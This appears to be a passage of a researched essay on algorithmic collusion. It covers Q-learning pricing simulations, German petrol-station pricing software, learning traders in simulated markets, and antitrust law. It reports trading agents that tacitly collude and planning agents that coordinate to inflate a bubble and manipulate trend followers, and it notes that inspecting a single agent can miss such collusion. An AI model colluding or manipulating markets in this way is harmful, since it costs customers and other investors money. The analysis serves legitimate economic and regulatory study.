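Both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, although only about 43 percent of the simulations ended in a collusive equilibrium. Many of the high prices were therefore not supported by an equilibrium threat of punishment. The results also show that Q-learning can find a punishment scheme, and often does when the table is small enough to learn well.

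Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-price-cut test without being an equilibrium. Both sellers normally charge the monopoly price, and they charge the Nash price only after a round in which seller 1 undercut seller 2. If an experimenter makes seller 1 cut its price, both charge the Nash price in the next round and then return to the monopoly price. Seller 1 gains 0.03 and then loses 0.11, so the price cut appears to trigger an effective punishment.

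Seller 1, however, never reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could undercut in every round and earn 0.37 instead of 0.34. Forcing seller 2 to cut its price would expose this flaw. With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all, but a best-response calculation like the one in the 2026 audit can check any given pair for this flaw.

Their other objection is that a competitor does not have to use Q-learning. They tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard algorithm that ignores the rival's past prices, rates each of its own prices by the profit that price has earned, and charges higher-rated prices more often. They measured success on a scale like the profit gain, but counted discounted profit from the first round onward. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning sellers scored 0.49 each. When one switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its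 Q-learning rival scored 0.26.

With the baseline discount factor of 0.95, switching made almost no difference, because profits after round 165 contribute less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total. The Q-learning sellers still price almost entirely at random until then, so the high profits at the end of a session come too late to add much.

The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that to collude, competitors would have to adopt the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and the same set of prices. It argues that such close synchronization suggests they would need an explicit cartel agreement.

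### The case that the collusion is genuine

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, accept that some high prices are spurious, but argue that how sellers explore determines whether collusion is genuine or spurious. A seller that starts with very high profit estimates for every price will switch prices whenever its estimate for the current price falls, and can settle on a high price without learning any threat of punishment. They reaffirm that sellers learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random, as in the 2020 experiment.

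The 2020 experiment's best evidence that punishment sustains high prices is that very impatient sellers and sellers without memory priced almost competitively. This pattern would be less expected if high prices came only from exploration ending too early. The 2026 audit used the same discount factor and memory throughout, so it does not provide another explanation for the pattern.

Failure with a new partner also does not refute the claim that a threat sustained prices in the original market. Two strategies can form an equilibrium even if neither works with other partners. Re-matching tests only whether a seller still coordinates in a new market.

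The profit tests are more direct, and their results differ because they consider different alternatives. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete because it works against a one-round undercut but not against the best available plan. So whether the prices would last in a real market depends on what rivals try. A manager who cuts the price for one round and sees profits fall might well stop there, but a competitor that can keep testing its rival's software is more likely to find the profitable plan.

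### What inspection of one agent can find

The audited sellers react to price cuts, so a penalty like Sivachandran and Paleja's would detect a response. But the sellers also lower their prices by about as much after a price rise, so the response is poor evidence of a threat to punish undercutting. Removing the reaction might still lower prices by making a simple undercut profitable, or it might change nothing if the sellers had already stopped trying other prices. The audit did not test this, since none of its experiments removed the reaction and retrained the sellers.

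The same sellers charge about 1.78 with their old partners and 1.53 with new ones, although their tables have not changed. If the high price is a convention between two particular sellers, an inspector who reads only one seller's table may find no offending rule. The table would contain high prices in the few states that the pair visits and entries with no clear pattern elsewhere. The inspector would need both policies to predict the price, and a penalty based on the result would depend on a partner that the agent's designer does not control.

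This conclusion is based on sellers that use lookup tables in one simulated market, with one demand curve and a discount factor of 0.95. Researchers can also test neural-network sellers by forcing price rises and re-matching partners, but the argument that prices must return to a resting point depends on the small number of states. A network may also keep more of its behaviour with a new partner, because it generalizes across similar prices. If it has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, researchers could find that rule by inspecting that agent alone.

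## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Outside simulations, researchers usually cannot tell whether software sets a price, let alone what rule it follows. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, worked around this problem with price data from Germany's petrol stations. They found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

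### Prices reported by the minute

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a federal transparency unit, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. The government introduced the system partly because of concerns about tacit collusion, and hoped it would help drivers find cheap fuel. But the same data let each station watch its rivals almost continuously, which in theory makes it easier to punish undercutting.

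An earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. A station's margin is its pump price for standard petrol minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. Margins averaged 8.3 cents per litre, on a pump price of about €1.36. The researchers treated each postcode as a market, which gave them 2,094 markets with one station and 1,307 with two. They had no sales data, so they could not calculate a Nash or monopoly price or express a rise in margins as a profit gain.

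In December 2017, the trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since that summer, but a2i told researchers that it had never been active in Germany. According to a2i, the program collects a station's prices and sales, its rivals' prices, and other information such as traffic. A neural network learns how these inputs relate to outcomes, and the program then sets prices to meet the owner's goal. Another supplier says that 80 to 90 percent of owners keep the default settings. Suppliers and fuel retailers do not disclose which stations use such software.

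### Finding the adopters

The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station priced. For every station and every candidate week τ, they fitted the equation

y(t) = α + β × D(t) + γ × oil price(t) + error

Here y is a measure of pricing behaviour, such as the number of price changes, and D is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on. A large β means the behaviour shifted in that week. The researchers chose the week for which allowing a shift most improved the fit, a method called the Quandt likelihood ratio test.

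The 2021 draft applied the test to the number of price changes, their average size, and how quickly a station responded to its nearest rival. At stations with a break in the number of changes, that number rose from about 6 a day to 9. At those with a break in response time, it fell from 64 minutes to 54. The final version dropped the size of price changes and added responses to crude oil prices and local weather, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its co-authors, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A station counted as an adopter if its strongest breaks in at least two behaviours came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

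A single break is weak evidence that a station adopted pricing software, because 12,919 of the 13,022 stations tested in the 2021 draft had a significant break in the number of price changes. The classification therefore depends on two breaks coming close together, and some will do so by chance. If breaks fell in random weeks over the roughly 110 weeks tested, two would land within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. With three breaks, at least one pair would be that close about a fifth of the time.

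Chance matches would also be more common at stations with close competitors, because only those stations had a response time to measure. The researchers repeated the analysis without that measure, and their results on margins still held. The cluster of breaks in mid-2017 suggests that something real changed, but any other nationwide change in pricing practice could have produced it.

### Why the study needed headquarters' decisions

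Stations choose whether to adopt pricing software, so adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. In 2016, before most adoption, future adopters were in denser areas and had more competitors. If stations turn to software when competition gets tougher, a simple comparison will hide any increase in margins that the software causes. The simple comparison in the 2021 draft showed no change in margins.

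To get around this, the researchers used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose adoption by the station's brand, because headquarters can subsidize new technology and train staff, and it makes these decisions nationally, without regard to conditions at one station. Nobody disclosed these decisions either, so the researchers measured brand adoption by the share of the brand's other stations that they had classified as adopters. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt.

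The estimated rise in margins depends entirely on this instrument. If a brand's headquarters introduced software and also told its stations to undercut less, the estimate would include the effect of both. As a check, the researchers substituted the adoption share of a different brand and found no effect. This makes a general trend across brands a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a second change within the same brand. They also tried local broadband quality as an instrument and again found a rise in margins, but the estimates in the working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) were about five times as large.

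The 2021 draft describes its estimates as lower bounds because the method probably misses some adopters. With an instrument, however, failing to detect adopters can exaggerate an effect, though it can't create one. Suppose adoption is 40 percentage points higher in one brand than in another, and average margins are 0.4 cents higher. The implied effect is 1 cent per adopting station. If the break test finds only half of the adopters, the measured gap in adoption is 20 points and the implied effect doubles to 2 cents.

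### Margins by type of market

The estimates grew as the study went through its versions:

| | 2020 working paper | 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours tested for breaks | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Longest gap allowed between breaks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Rise in margins when a station adopts | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Rise when all stations in a small market adopt | 28% | 38% | Almost 40% |

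The last row covers markets with two stations in the first two versions and markets with two or three in the final version. The final version's figures come from Clark and Ershov's summary.

The published study reports no increase in margins for local monopolists. This is the main evidence that the software affected competition, because a station with no rivals could still benefit from better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices. In the 2021 draft, the estimated rise in margins was 0.3 cents per litre for monopolists (95 percent confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.3) and 0.9 cents for stations with rivals. The monopolists' interval includes 0.9, so that draft did not clearly establish a difference between the two groups.

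The result also depended on how large an area the researchers counted as a market. When they defined a monopolist as a station with no rival within one kilometre, monopolists' margins rose by 0.7 cents and other stations' by 0.9 cents. They point out that many of these monopolists had competitors only slightly farther away. Clark and Ershov describe the effect in the final version as much stronger where stations have rivals.

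In markets with two stations, the 2021 draft found no detectable change in either station's margins when only one adopted pricing software, and so no sign that the adopter had gained at its rival's expense. When both adopted it, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre and pump prices by 4 cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

That estimate comes from only about 100 markets. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, 780 never had an adopter and 390 never had more than one. In 69 markets, the second station adopted after the first, and in about 30 both appeared to adopt in the same month. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66 percent of the usual margin, so it is clearer that margins rose than that they rose by nearly 40 percent.

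### The delay before margins rose

Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft found that when both stations adopted the software, margins rose mostly after the first year. The estimated increase was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after a year. Only the last figure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A delayed rise is what we would expect if the programs had to learn to collude. If they simply failed to compete well, margins should have jumped at adoption and perhaps fallen as the programs improved. Assad and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned tacitly collusive strategies over time, as the simulated Q-learning sellers had.

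The comparison with simulations is weaker than it looks. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, whereas simulated table-based sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. A real program may learn faster, or train on past data before a station uses it, but then a year's delay no longer matches the simulations. People can also be slow to coordinate, so we can't tell from the delay whether programs or managers were learning. The 2021 draft cites research showing that vitamin cartels and Australian petrol retailers took years to raise prices.

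Most adopters started using the software in 2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the estimated effect more than a year after adoption comes largely from 2018. Anything else that raised margins in markets with adopters late in the sample could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the software.

The researchers also found that after both stations adopted the software, a station became 18 percentage points more likely to answer a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting also seemed to disappear. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days, and this fell to roughly zero afterwards. The researchers argue that the programs learned from each other's reactions that undercutting was unprofitable.

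Part of this finding follows from the method, which used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption. That does not explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts. But quick matching can weaken competition even if the software has not learned to punish price cuts. A station that cuts its price gains little if its rival follows within minutes, even if the rival is only trying to keep its own customers. In 2015, Shell introduced a guarantee for loyalty-card holders that matched the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and the draft cites studies that found the guarantee quickly raised average petrol prices. A software supplier could program a similar rule from the start, and matching did become more frequent within six months of adoption, before the rise in margins was statistically clear.

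### Other explanations

The researchers never saw the algorithms. Published descriptions of a2i's software don't mention experimenting with prices, and according to the 2021 draft, the software seems closer to passive learning, in which a program learns only from the responses it happens to observe. A program that learns this way and maximizes immediate profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, according to a 1990 result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. The German programs may have worked differently or planned further ahead, but the price data can't show whether they did.

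A change in competition fits the overall pattern better than the possibility that software needs a year to learn ordinary demand, including how many drivers will pay more at a particular hour. Learning demand would explain the delay, but it would not easily explain why margins stayed flat at monopolists and in markets with one adopter, which should benefit from the same knowledge. It remains a possible explanation because the confidence intervals are wide, particularly for the 2021 figures.

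Another possibility is that faster pricing raises prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes some online retailers whose technology changed prices more often and responded automatically to rivals. In the paper's model, simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, and prices are highest where firms' technologies differ most. The German researchers looked for this effect in markets where only one station had adopted the software, and found no rise in the other station's margins. This is evidence against the model as an account of these markets, but not against every explanation in which quick matching alone raises prices.

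A shared supplier would fit the pattern especially well, because a program used by both stations could coordinate their prices, either by design or by applying one rule to both. Margins would then rise only when both stations became customers. The researchers could not tell which stations shared a supplier, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of pricing software to find out. The supplier is known in American apartment rentals, where Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found both anticompetitive and procompetitive effects.

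All of this evidence is indirect. Assad and colleagues state in a legal disclaimer that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand they mention. Their results suggest that a loss of competition is a more likely explanation than better forecasting alone, but do not show that any program learned to punish its rivals.

### One price rise a day

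German petrol pricing has since changed. By early 2026, stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day, typically in seven or eight cycles of rises and falls. On 1 April 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel costs, Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon. They can still cut prices at any time.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins in the two weeks before the rule took effect with those in the two weeks after. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents per litre, while diesel margins showed no clear change. Prices went from several cycles a day to one, with the lowest prices in the late morning. The study covers only four weeks, and it had no control group because the rule applied to every station at once. A shock to petrol margins in the same days could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

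It is unclear whether the increase involves tacit collusion. When prices move in cycles, one seller has to raise them first and risk losing customers, as one of Klein's simulated sellers repeatedly did. A fixed time for increases lets all stations raise prices together. But even a station that isn't trying to coordinate has a reason to start high at noon, because it can lower its price within minutes but must wait a day to raise it. Jung and colleagues did not measure which stations used software, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier study.

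The federal government's first review later also found that prices were steadier, with stations now making only six or seven changes, but that fuel has probably not become cheaper, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. Small and independent stations had the largest margin increases in the April study, yet about two thirds of the independents in a trade association's survey wanted the rule abolished, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026). In September, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, took up the question of abolishing the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

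### A penalty on one of two stations

According to the German estimates, margins in a two-station market do not change when only one station installs pricing software. If the second station installs it too, margins at both eventually rise, even though the first station's owner has done nothing new. A penalty for high margins would therefore penalize the first owner for the second owner's decision, while a penalty for using the software would also fall on stations whose use of it does not raise prices.

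A penalty on the station's own pricing policy might work better, but it would have to continue after the software is in use. In two-station markets where only one station had adopted the software, stations became only about 2 percentage points more likely to match a price cut within five minutes. Where both had adopted it, the increase was 6 points in the first six months and 23 points after a year. Testing the first station's program before the second station adopted might therefore have revealed almost nothing to penalize.

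Prevention could be easier if margins rise only when every station takes part, because changing the behaviour of one station in each local market could then be enough to keep them down. A supplier that served several stations could build the penalty into its default settings, which most owners never change. But if the unpenalized software brings an extra 3 cents per litre once both stations use it, each owner has a reason to prefer it. The German data also compare stations that adopted software with stations that didn't, so they can't show how a station would price using penalized software.

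## Learning traders in simulated securities markets

Traders in a securities market usually cannot see who else is trading or how much, only the price that results from everyone's orders, whereas petrol stations can read their rivals' posted prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a securities market and found that Q-learning traders could still earn more than they would under competition. Under some conditions the traders punished one another for trading too heavily, while under others they all made the same learning error, which happened to benefit them all without any threat of punishment.

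### Why trading less pays

In each round, the participants trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round, like an option in its final hours. Its true value, v, averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know v and choose how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders place random orders, for example because they need cash.
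- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about v. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed it. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

With two speculators and the paper's baseline settings, the price is approximately

p = 1 + 0.002 × (x₁ + x₂ + u)

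where x₁ and x₂ are the speculators' orders and u is the noise traders' order. Speculator 1 earns (v − p) × x₁. If the asset is worth 2 and the noise averages out to zero, the outcomes are:

| Situation | Speculators' orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trade at the Nash level | 167 and 167 | 1.667 | 55.6 each |
| Both trade at the level that maximises joint profit | 125 and 125 | 1.500 | 62.5 each |
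| One trades more while the other holds back | 188 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Each unit that one speculator buys raises the price both pay for every unit. A speculator that considers only its own profit ignores this cost to its rival, so together they buy more than would maximize their joint profit. If both buy less, they earn 0.50 per unit instead of 0.33. After bad news, the same reasoning applies to selling.

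The arithmetic is the same as for firms that choose how much to produce, as in Waltman and Kaymak's experiment, with orders in place of output. The profit gain therefore means the same thing here.

### Punishing a rival nobody can see

A speculator cannot observe its rival's order, but it can compare the last price with the asset's true value once that is known. If the price moved further than restrained trading would explain, someone probably traded heavily. In a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984, such a move triggers a period of competitive trading that lowers every speculator's profits. Noise can also trigger this punishment, so it sometimes occurs when nobody has cheated.

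Dou and colleagues gave each Q-learning trader a choice of 15 order sizes. The state consisted of the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. With very little noise and a strong presence of insensitive investors, the average profit gain was 0.75, which put profits about 10 percent above the Nash level. Traders can reach a gain of 0.75 by moving only halfway from the Nash order to the joint-profit order.

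The researchers then disturbed the trained traders by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. When this order was 0.25 percent of a speculator's typical order, the traders did not react. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount in all three cases, and the reaction continued more weakly in the round after. A price trigger would produce this pattern, with no reaction below some threshold and a roughly constant reaction above it. When the researchers instead forced one speculator to trade more for a round, it gained at its rival's expense, and then both traded heavily and earned less than usual.

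These reactions closely resembled the theoretical strategy, but the researchers chose the length, threshold and probability of the theoretical punishment to match the simulated results. The shocks also pushed the price only in the direction that a cheating rival would. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents reacted to favourable surprises as well, so testing shocks in the opposite direction would be informative here.

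Two other experiments give better evidence that punishment matters. When the researchers stopped the traders from observing the last price, the profit gain fell to zero. In the other experiment, the profit gain rose as the discount factor increased from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected if traders hold back to protect future profits. The paper describes the outcome as approximately a Nash equilibrium because no local deviation was profitable. A longer plan might still be profitable, as it was against the pricing agents.

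The traders did not need to work out what their rivals were doing. Dou and colleagues explain the learning process in stages:

1. While everyone trades at random, large orders earn the most, so their value estimates rise.
2. As random trading fades, all the traders place large orders, the price moves strongly with the news, and profits fall. The estimates for large orders fall with them.
3. Small orders eventually look better in states where the last price moved only moderately. Placing them keeps the next price movement moderate too, so the traders return to the same states and the high estimates reinforce themselves.
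4. After a strong price movement, large orders remain the best choice, and this serves as the punishment.

Price triggers work only if the price reveals how heavily the speculators traded. They prevailed only when the standard deviation of noise orders was below about 3 units, or roughly 2 percent of a speculator's typical order, and had almost disappeared above about 20 units.

The researchers prove that a price-trigger equilibrium cannot exist when there are few insensitive investors, even if noise is low. In that case, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators already trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and they trade even more cautiously when there is less noise to conceal their orders. The price therefore remains a poor guide to their orders.

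### A learning error that benefits everyone

Collusive profits returned when noise was high, although the traders no longer reacted to one another. Suppose noise orders have a standard deviation of 100, so that a typical one moves the price by 0.20. In the example above, this changes the profit on an order of 188 by about 38 and on an order of 125 by 25. The advantage of the larger order is only about 8, so a trader can easily misjudge it.

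Q-learning corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. After a lucky round, a trader overrates a large order and keeps placing it until more typical results bring the estimate down. After an unlucky round, the trader underrates the order and avoids it, so the estimate stays too low. Large orders are more likely to be abandoned this way because their profits vary more. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Since all the traders make the same error, they all place smaller orders, and their joint profit rises.

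When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order in this market, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round, the first trader returned to its old order and the rival did not respond. Changing the discount factor had little effect. More noise increased the profit gain here but reduced it in markets with price triggers, so the profit gain first falls and then rises as noise increases. The same learning error appeared in markets with few insensitive investors, whatever the level of noise.

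The 2025 paper reports significant supra-competitive profits across the whole range of noise. Goldstein (2026), one of its coauthors, later gave a narrower account in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, placing collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle".

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues would call the high-noise result spurious. The definition Dou and colleagues use requires only that traders earn more than the Nash profit and that each could gain for a round by deviating at the others' expense. In this market, any two speculators that place equal orders slightly below the Nash level meet both conditions. The definition therefore captures the harm without showing whether it results from a threat or a mistake.

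An earlier draft tested how much the error depends on the learning method. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, and they profited more from the error when they forgot old experience faster. In an extension, the speculators could also choose how sophisticated their learning would be. Dou and colleagues report that the speculators could all settle on less advanced algorithms, even though one could have earned more by upgrading alone. Real trading firms compete on technology, so their managers would probably not pass up such an opportunity.

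Traders could also make similar errors if their algorithms come from the same supplier or share an underlying model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that markets able to withstand random traders may not withstand traders whose errors are correlated.

### Who pays

The speculators' profits come from different people depending on the market. These are the average amounts in the simulations with two speculators:

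| Insensitive investors | Noise (standard deviation) | Each speculator | Insensitive investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Many | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | +0.54 | Negligible | −1.08 |

Market makers roughly broke even throughout. Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the speculators know the asset's value and their trading partners do not. In the market with the least noise, each speculator would earn about 49 at the Nash level, so collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54.

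Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the example with an asset worth 2, the price moves two thirds of the way from 1 to 2 under competition, but only half of the way if the speculators maximise joint profit. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of the speculators' combined order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. This ratio falls by about 23 percent if both speculators move halfway from the competitive order to the joint-profit order.

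Markets with more collusion also had lower liquidity and larger pricing errors, whether the collusion came from price triggers or from the learning error. As the number of speculators rose to nine, the profit gain eventually fell, and liquidity and informativeness improved relative to the cartel benchmark.

### Agents that plan ahead

The traders in these experiments chose orders by looking up what had worked before. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the traders also had planning modules that predict how today's orders will affect later opportunities. The market included trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price.

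After good news, the planning agents bought heavily together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The rise attracted trend followers, and the agents then sold as the price came back down. Goldstein describes this as manipulation and notes that the simpler Q-learning traders did not do it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) also presents the work as a warning about speculators coordinating to manipulate trend followers.

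Coordination of this kind is harder to sustain than mutual restraint. Once a bubble is large, each agent has a reason to abandon the plan, for instance by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the other agents can do little to punish a deviation. According to Dou, the agents still learned to coordinate without communicating, through a more elaborate set of price triggers, and converged on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong.

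The planning agents colluded by trading more aggressively, whereas the earlier traders colluded by trading less. Unusually small orders are therefore no better a sign of collusion than unusually large ones.

### Market makers

Market makers set prices, so they resemble retail sellers more closely than speculators do. A market maker, or dealer, quotes a buying price and a higher selling price, and the spread between them is its margin. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) studied independent Q-learning dealers and found that adding more of them did not necessarily eliminate supra-competitive spreads. Cont and Xiong's *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (2024) used neural-network learners that shared no information, and also found that spreads could end up above the competitive level.

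The rewards in the 2022 study already included a penalty for changes in a dealer's inventory. A designer can calculate that penalty from the dealer's own trades, but whether a spread is collusive also depends on the other dealers' quotes and on the risks they all face.

In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) found that even very simple learners can drive prices up. In their model, one market maker trades an asset back and forth with one market taker, such as a pension fund. The maker chooses how strongly each trade moves the price, and the taker chooses how much to trade. Both use gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting their strategies in small steps to increase their expected wealth in the next round.

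Suppose the taker buys with probability φ, each purchase raises the price by a fraction a, and each sale lowers it by a fraction b. The paper calls the pair's strategies collusive if

φ × log(1 + a) + (1 − φ) × log(1 − b) > 0

If purchases and sales are equally likely, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the left side is about 0.005. The price then grows about half a percent faster per round than in a market where trades do not move the price. After 1,000 rounds, it would typically be about 130 times as high as in that market. Foscari and colleagues show that the learning process leads to strategies that meet this condition, even in highly liquid markets with small trades.

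Both agents own some of the asset and value it at the current price, so a rising price increases their measured wealth even if nobody outside the pair buys at that price. The paper proves that collusion maximises social welfare, which it defines as the two agents' total wealth at market prices. This makes the model a poor guide to the harm that dealers might do to customers. The agents also look only one round ahead, so later punishment cannot deter them. The result is stronger evidence that individual profit-seeking can distort a price than that simple learning algorithms discover how to use threats.

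Other researchers study agents that sell a large holding in small pieces, where each sale lowers the price for the other sellers. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) attributes high profits among such agents to memory. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines whether they also learn to punish one another.

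### The objection that this is ordinary trading

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the commentator Aaron Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word for these results, because colluding means having a secret agreement and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". In economics, tacit collusion needs no agreement, so his objection concerns the label more than the findings. Whether the law should use the economists' meaning is a separate question.

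Brown's title makes a more substantial claim, that this is how markets work. Informed traders hold back even when they compete, because large orders move the price against them. In the two-speculator example, competitive trading still leaves a third of the news out of the price. Cautious buying by a hedge fund is therefore evidence of collusion only if the fund holds back more than it would under competition.

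The objection is strongest against the learning error, over-pruning, which Dou and colleagues compare to risk aversion. Human traders who dislike large losses would also place smaller orders and might earn higher joint profits as a result, but few people would call this collusion. Price triggers are harder to dismiss as ordinary caution, because the extra profits disappeared when the traders could no longer see the last price.

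### Evidence from real markets

No study has yet used real market data to test for collusion between trading algorithms, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol retailers. Goldstein says researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, and therefore relies on simulations. According to an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler said as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. This was a regulator's remark rather than a measurement. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, which shows that the technology is in use but not that it leads to collusion.

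In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that human market makers on Nasdaq avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Without odd eighths, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5. Christie and Schultz later asked whether the dealers had implicitly colluded. However, the dealers could see one another's quotes, so the case is limited evidence about speculators who place anonymous orders.

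Goldstein argues that simulations of AI agents raise fewer doubts about real-world relevance than experiments on people, because the agents have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one concern, but a simulated market can still have the wrong amount of noise, too few traders, or rivals that trained together. He also suggests in conference slides that human traders may keep an advantage in many cases, and the collusion experiments included no human speculators competing for the same profits.

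Fast trading shortens the time algorithms need to learn by less than the pace of modern markets suggests. In 2025 workshop slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute describes the paper's question as how algorithms behave "once learning has stabilized". In the simulations, learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would fill more than three years of ordinary trading days. A round also ends only when the asset's true value becomes known, so an option that expires daily allows only one round a day.

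Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their software in simulated markets first. But the software may then face unfamiliar rivals when it starts trading, the same problem that arises with pricing software. A shared habit of placing small orders might survive a change of rivals more easily than a price trigger, because the habit does not depend on how anyone responds.

### What carries over from pricing to trading

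In both settings, each agent pursues only its own profit, regardless of the cost to the others, and the agents can end up in an arrangement that harms people outside the group. The settings differ mainly in what agents and inspectors can observe.

Retail sellers can easily identify a rival that undercuts them, whereas speculators react to the price without knowing who moved it. This anonymity makes threats of retaliation harder to sustain, especially in a market with many traders. It also prevents an inspector from simply measuring how an agent responds to a particular rival.

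Collusion between retailers raises prices, whereas collusion between speculators keeps the price too low after good news and too high after bad news. A price cap would therefore be useless, and a test for collusion would need estimates of what the asset was worth and how heavily the traders would have traded if they had been competing. An option's payoff at expiry gives an inspector part of that information, but a company's shares have no date on which their true value becomes known.

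A penalty on an agent's policy would be easiest to write in the simulated market with little noise, where each asset expires before the next one appears and its price contains no information about the next asset's value. A trader has reason to react to the last asset's price only if its rivals do. A designer could therefore penalise any such reaction, and the experiment that hid the last price suggests that this would eliminate the extra profit.

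Real traders use past prices to estimate an asset's current value, so a similar penalty would also punish ordinary analysis. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting memory or complexity could make matters worse by strengthening the learning error. Traders that share this error do not react to one another, so the penalty would have nothing to detect. A penalty on small orders might affect them, but it would encourage planning agents to trade more aggressively, which is how they create bubbles.

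## Whether the law prohibits it

Tacit collusion is mostly lawful in the United States and the European Union, even where it costs customers as much as a cartel would. In 2011, a US appeals court considered four petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard whose prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than those on nearby Cape Cod. The judges did not infer a conspiracy, because each station could easily watch the others' prices and expect them to follow an increase. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) recounts that the court agreed with the stations that they were not supposed to stop posting their prices.

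### Agreement and concerted practice

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement, described as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. A firm that simply decides to match a competitor's price increase has made no agreement, as *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (2026) explains. Parallel prices are therefore not enough to prove a violation, and a plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as evidence that the firms exchanged information or acted against their own interests.

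Harrington argues that, in practice, courts look for signs of communication. In 1974, the estate agent John Foley invited nine competitors to dinner and announced that he would raise his commission from six to seven percent. Many of them later did the same, and a court convicted them although nobody had proved that they exchanged promises. Foley could have had an innocent reason to announce the increase publicly, but not to announce it at a private dinner for competitors.

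Sethi gives two reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion. First, it is hard to prove, because rising costs can also make competitors raise their prices together. Second, it is hard to remedy. A judge cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react, and the alternatives are to hide prices from customers or have a court set them.

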